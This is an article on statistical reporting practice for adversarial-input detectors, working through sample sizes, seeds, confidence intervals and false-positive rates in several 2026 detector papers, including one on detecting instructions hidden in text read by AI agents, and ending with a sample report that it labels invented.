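Three of the papers, all by Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), deal with image detectors. *Learning to Verify* trains a second classifier to check the first one's predictions. *GraphRectify* describes a way to keep using a detector after an operator replaces the classifier it was built for. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* describes a detector that measures how well an image matches 70 general text prompts.

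In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) turn a classifier's internal activity into a graph and search it for signs of an attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* calls its detector SAEgis. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) look for instructions that an attacker has hidden in text read by an AI agent, such as a web page.

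| Paper | Clean test samples | Runs | What the seed changes | Meaning of ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Verify* | 2,000 images, equal numbers per class | 3 | not stated | standard deviation |
| *GraphRectify* | 1,024 test images, clean share not stated | 3 | classifier training, images used to adapt the detector | standard deviation of averages |
| Response profiles | 15% of each dataset, number not stated | no repeats reported | – | no ± |
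| *NeuroTrace* | 200 per attack in the main tests | no repeats reported | – | no ± |
| SAEgis | 100 per dataset | no repeats reported | – | no ± |
| Liu and colleagues | agent tasks with no hidden instruction | no repeats in the main results | – | no ± in the main results |

Only two of the six give any measure of variation, and both base it on three seeds. Some other work from 2026 does much more. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on 50 reference sets.

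NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors in its 2025 checklist to say which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. The checklist has no specific question about clean samples, so a paper could satisfy it without clearly describing its negatives.

### Identify the clean samples

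The name of a dataset isn't enough to identify the clean pool. All three papers by Vashagh and Razavi-Far use the image collections CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but each splits them differently. *Learning to Verify* takes its clean test images from the official test set. *GraphRectify* merges all the labelled images, sets aside 20% for testing, and shrinks the STL-10 images from 96×96 pixels to 32×32. The response-profile paper sets aside 15%. An image that one paper uses for testing could be a training image in another.

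A paper should therefore name the pool and state the rule for drawing from it, including whether the rule removes inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Learning to Verify* leaves readers to infer this from the classifier's accuracy on the 2,000 clean images, which is 93.4% for CIFAR-10 and 73.4% for STL-10. The clean set must include misclassified images, which make up more than a quarter of it for STL-10, while the attacks start only from correctly classified images. This difference could matter a lot for STL-10 because misclassified images can cause far more false alarms than others.

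Publishing an identifier for every sample lets other researchers rebuild the test and check whether it overlaps with their training data. A seed alone may not be enough, because the same seed can select different samples if the file order or software has changed. Ben Hmida and colleagues set a good example by releasing each graph with a record of its attack type, the model behind it, and whether it belongs to the training, validation or test data.

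### Give the size of each class

The number of clean samples limits which false-positive rates a test can measure. *NeuroTrace* includes transfer tests, in which the detector is trained on one kind of attack and tested on another. The paper doesn't give the number of samples for these tests, but they seem to have used 30 clean and 30 attacked inputs. Every TPR and FPR is a multiple of 1/30, and the AUROCs of 99.89% and 99.78% match one and two pairs out of $30\times30=900$ being in the wrong order.

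With 30 clean inputs, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 3.3%, so the "TPR at 1% FPR" in those tests is the detection rate with no false alarms. A detector that raises no false alarms on 30 inputs could still have a true FPR of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence, because $0.905^{30}\approx0.05$. With 200 clean inputs, that upper limit would be 1.5%.

Readers who know the class sizes can also calculate results that a paper leaves out. For fast-gradient attacks, Ben Hmida and colleagues report 97.5% recall and 96.06% precision in their main tests, which used 200 inputs per class. The detector therefore caught 195 attacks and raised 8 false alarms, since $195/203=96.06\%$. Its FPR at that threshold was 8 of 200, or 4%, which isn't in the table.

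For detectors inside AI agents, researchers may instead measure the harm from false alarms by how many tasks the agent completes. Liu and colleagues report clean utility, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly when there is no attack. In AgentDyn, one of their two main benchmarks, every clean utility is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests 60 tasks. Clean utility is 46.7% without a defence and 53.3% with a simple defence called Sandwich. The difference is only four tasks, and the standard deviation from sampling 60 tasks is about 6.4 points for each figure, so the higher score is weak evidence that the defence helps the agent with ordinary work.

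### Say what the seed controls and show every run

A paper should list each random step and say whether the seed changes it. *Learning to Verify* gives its seeds as 0, 1 and 2 but doesn't say what they control. We can infer that they affect the classifier's training, because the classifier's accuracy on the full official test set differs between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on STL-10. But we can't tell whether the seeds also change which 2,000 clean images are used.

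Against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector's TPR at 5% FPR is 38.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With 1,000 attacks and 2,000 clean images, sampling should contribute only two or three points to that standard deviation. Retraining probably accounts for most of the rest, so a larger clean set wouldn't reduce the variation much.

*GraphRectify* keeps the split into training, validation and test data fixed, while the classifiers and the images used to adapt the detector depend on the seed. Within each seed, it evaluates every detector on the same test images, with the same random starting points for the attacks.

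Reporting the result of each run takes little space and lets readers catch mistakes. *Learning to Verify* reports the share of attacks that get past its detector, with and without one component of the method. According to the caption, all the results cover three seeds. For PGD attacks on the SVHN house numbers, the share for the full method is 56.35%. But each run has 1,000 attacks, so its result must be a multiple of 0.1%, and no three such results can average 56.35%. Two results could give that average, for example 55.3% and 57.4%, which also match the published standard deviation of 1.48.

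Another table in the paper gives 56.90 ± 1.42% for the same detector and attack. Adding a third run at 58.0% produces exactly those figures, so the SVHN comparison seems to leave out one seed. This changes the average by only about half a point, but each table should state how many runs it includes.

Without repeated runs, small differences are hard to interpret. The response-profile paper reports an AUROC of 98.87% for its detector against PGD on CIFAR-10 in the main results. In a later test of the detector's components, the full version scores 98.70% with what seems to be the same dataset, model and attack. Removing one group of features lowers the AUROC to 98.55%. This 0.15-point drop is smaller than the 0.17-point difference between the two results for the full detector, so it doesn't show that those features help.

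### Name the interval and give its formula

Suppose $R$ independent runs have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$. A 95% t-interval for the long-run mean is

$$\bar x\pm t_{0.975,\,R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R}.$$

The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. It's larger for fewer runs because $s$ is then a less precise estimate.

In *GraphRectify*, the transferred detector has an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. The average gain over three seeds is 0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.011. The t-interval is

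$$0.037\pm4.30\times\frac{0.011}{\sqrt3}=0.037\pm0.027,$$

or about 0.010 to 0.064. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A reader who mistook "± 0.011" for a 95% interval would think the estimate was about two and a half times as precise as it is.

The division into training and test data stayed fixed, so the interval doesn't show how much the gain would change with a different division.

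A t-interval also works badly for rates close to zero. In *Learning to Verify*, one baseline detects 0.60 ± 0.61% of attacks, which would give an interval from −0.9% to 2.1%, even though a detection rate can't be negative. It's better here to report the results of the three runs and the number of attacks in each.

### Report each attack before averaging

An average can hide a detector's failures. The 0.037 gain in *GraphRectify* covers four attacks, and the results for each one are quite different:

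| Attack | Trained from scratch | Transferred detector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.000 |
| PGD | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.064 |
| APGD-style | 0.877 | 0.912 | 0.035 |
| Carlini–Wagner-style | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.050 |

The average gain varies even more by dataset. It is 0.119 on SVHN and 0.018 on CIFAR-10, but on STL-10 the transferred detector does worse by about 0.027. Vashagh and Razavi-Far point out that training from scratch works better on STL-10 when data are scarce. Someone protecting a similar classifier would need that result more than the overall average.

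Averaging also changes what the ± measures. *GraphRectify* averages over attacks and classifiers within each seed, then reports the standard deviation of the three averages. If a new seed makes one attack easier to detect and another harder, the changes partly cancel, so the ± can be smaller than the variation for any single attack. STAKEOUT has the opposite problem because it pools all the individual measurements, which adds differences between attacks to the ±. Reporting a mean and a standard deviation for each attack avoids both problems.

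### Report the realized FPR next to the TPR

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The SAEgis paper sets its thresholds for an FPR of 2%, then reports precision, recall and F1. Its tests contain 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so we can recover the realized FPR. When the feature selection and threshold come from everyday photographs and the test uses medical images, the single-layer version has a recall of 92% and a precision of 69.1% against one attack. The number of false alarms is therefore

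$$92\times\left(\frac{1}{0.691}-1\right)\approx41.$$

The detector flagged 41% of the clean images instead of 2%. A version that combines three layers flagged 13%, and a simpler baseline flagged 98%. The baseline's F1-score of 67.1% may hide how poor it is, because a detector that flagged every image in this test would score 66.7%.

*Learning to Verify* reports the realized FPR, which averages between 5.1% and 5.6% on its three datasets for a target of 5%. It also gives the TPR at both 1% and 5% FPR for each attack. But readers need to know which threshold each figure is based on. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the TPR at 5% FPR is 38.8%, while the calibrated detector catches 42.8% of attacks (57.2% get past it). The detector has a separate threshold for each predicted class and a realized FPR slightly above 5%, which may explain the difference.

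The most useful numbers for an operator are the TPR and the realized FPR at the threshold the system would use. A TPR at an exact FPR on the test negatives is still useful for comparing detectors, as long as the paper labels it clearly.

The paper should also explain how its code finds the TPR when no threshold gives exactly the chosen FPR. In two malware tests, Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their detector separates clean and attacked inputs perfectly, yet they give its TPR at 1% FPR as 0% when it should be 100%. They say the metric becomes unstable in such cases and advise readers to consider it alongside the other metrics, but a correct rule for choosing the threshold would fix the problem.

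### Redraw the negatives from stored scores

Most detectors score each input separately, so testing a new selection of clean samples doesn't require running the detector again. An evaluator can do the following:

1. Score every sample in the clean pool once and save each score with the sample's identifier. Save the attack scores too.
2. Draw as many clean scores as the published test contains, without repeating any.
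3. Set the threshold by the same rule as in the published test and calculate the metrics.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. Report the result for the whole pool and the range that contains the middle 95% of the redraws.

The twenty-score example is small enough to check every possible draw. Its two clean draws contain twelve different scores between them:

.05 .10 .15 .20 .25 .30 .40 .45 .50 .56 .57 .58

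If these twelve clean samples are the whole pool, there are 66 ways to choose ten of them. The attacks stay the same, so the threshold for 90% TPR is still .55, and three of the twelve samples score above it.

| FPR at 90% TPR | Number of draws |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 27 |
| 30% | 36 |

The FPR for the whole pool is 25%. The first draw, with an FPR of 10%, was lucky, since only 3 of the 66 draws give a rate that low. The second draw, at 30%, was typical.

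Redrawing samples from stored scores takes much less time than generating new attacks. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to generate 5,000 attacked texts, or about 32 seconds per text. Ten new sets of that size could take more than 18 days, while ten thousand redraws from a saved list of clean scores should take seconds on an ordinary computer.

The time needed to score the pool depends on the detector. At its published speed, the detector in *Learning to Verify* could score 10,000 images in about 4 seconds, while the response-profile detector would need about 5 minutes. For *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and colleagues estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds per image in one part of their paper, but their measurements for the image classifier are 16 to 21 seconds. At the measured speed, 10,000 images would take between 44 and 59 hours. An evaluator with a detector this slow could score a smaller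 pool and state its size.

These redraws show only how much the result could change if someone drew another sample of the same size from the same pool. They leave out the error that all draws from one pool share, which the evaluator can estimate by bootstrapping the whole pool. Neither method shows how the result would change with clean inputs from another source.

Stored scores also apply to only one version of the detector. Retraining the classifier or changing the reference set changes the scores, so the evaluator has to score the pool again. If a separate calibration set determines the threshold, the evaluator should save and resample that set's scores too.

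### Keep the fixed list and add redraws

Using one fixed list of test samples, instead of redrawing them, helps readers compare papers because every detector faces the same inputs. No detector can win just because it received easier negatives. Fixing the list before anyone sees the scores also prevents researchers from choosing the draw that suits their detector best.

But a fixed list doesn't remove luck. If the first draw of ten clean scores became the standard list, every paper that used this detector would report an FPR of 10%, even though the rate for the whole pool is 25%. The agreement between papers would make the figure look more reliable than it is. A list can also favour one detector over another, because different detectors raise false alarms on different samples. And if researchers keep adjusting their detectors to do well on the same list, the results may stop reflecting performance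 on other inputs.

Researchers can keep the list and also test the detector on redrawn samples. The main result would still come from the list, so that readers can compare it with earlier papers. Researchers would also report the result for the whole pool and the range across redraws. If the list result falls near the edge of that range, readers know that the list is unusually easy or hard for this detector.

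Two detectors can use the same redraws. If detector A beats detector B on the list and in nearly all the redraws, their order doesn't depend much on which negatives the list contains. If B wins in a third of the redraws, the order on the list is weak evidence. (The share of redraws that A wins isn't the probability that A is better, because the draws overlap and all come from one pool.)

This works only if the pool is available, so anyone who publishes a standard list should also publish the pool it was drawn from and the rule for choosing it. Researchers who can't share the texts, for example because they are private conversations, could still publish the scores and an anonymous identifier for each text.

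### A sample report

The detector, data and numbers in this example are all invented.

> We took 10,000 film reviews from the official test set, including those that our classifier labels wrongly (about 8%). We split them at random into 2,000 calibration reviews and a clean pool of 8,000. Before scoring any reviews, we drew a test list of 1,000 from the pool. A public file lists the identifier and role of every review.
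>
> We ran the experiment five times, using a different seed to train the classifier and the detector and generating new attacks each time. The calibration reviews, clean pool and test list stayed the same. Each run had 1,000 successful attacks of each type, which we made from other reviews in the official test set.
>
> We set the threshold on the calibration reviews for a target FPR of 1%. The table shows the TPR at that threshold and the realized FPR on the whole clean pool, in percent. The intervals are 95% t-intervals over the five runs, $\bar x\pm2.78\,s/\sqrt5$.
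>
> | Measure | Runs 1 to 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | TPR, synonym attacks | 71, 74, 69, 75, 71 | 72.0 | 69.0 to 75.0 |
> | TPR, typing errors | 38, 45, 41, 33, 43 | 40.0 | 34.2 to 45.8 |
> | TPR, paraphrases | 55, 58, 52, 57, 53 | 55.0 | 51.8 to 58.2 |
> | TPR, average of the three | 54.7, 59.0, 54.0, 55.0, 55.7 | 55.7 | 53.2 to 58.1 |
> | Realized FPR | 0.9, 1.2, 1.0, 1.3, 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
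>
> In run 1, the detector flagged 12 of the 1,000 reviews on the test list (1.2%) and 72 of the 8,000 in the pool (0.9%). We then redrew 1,000 reviews from the pool 10,000 times, keeping the threshold fixed. The middle 95% of the false-positive rates ran from 0.4% to 1.5%.
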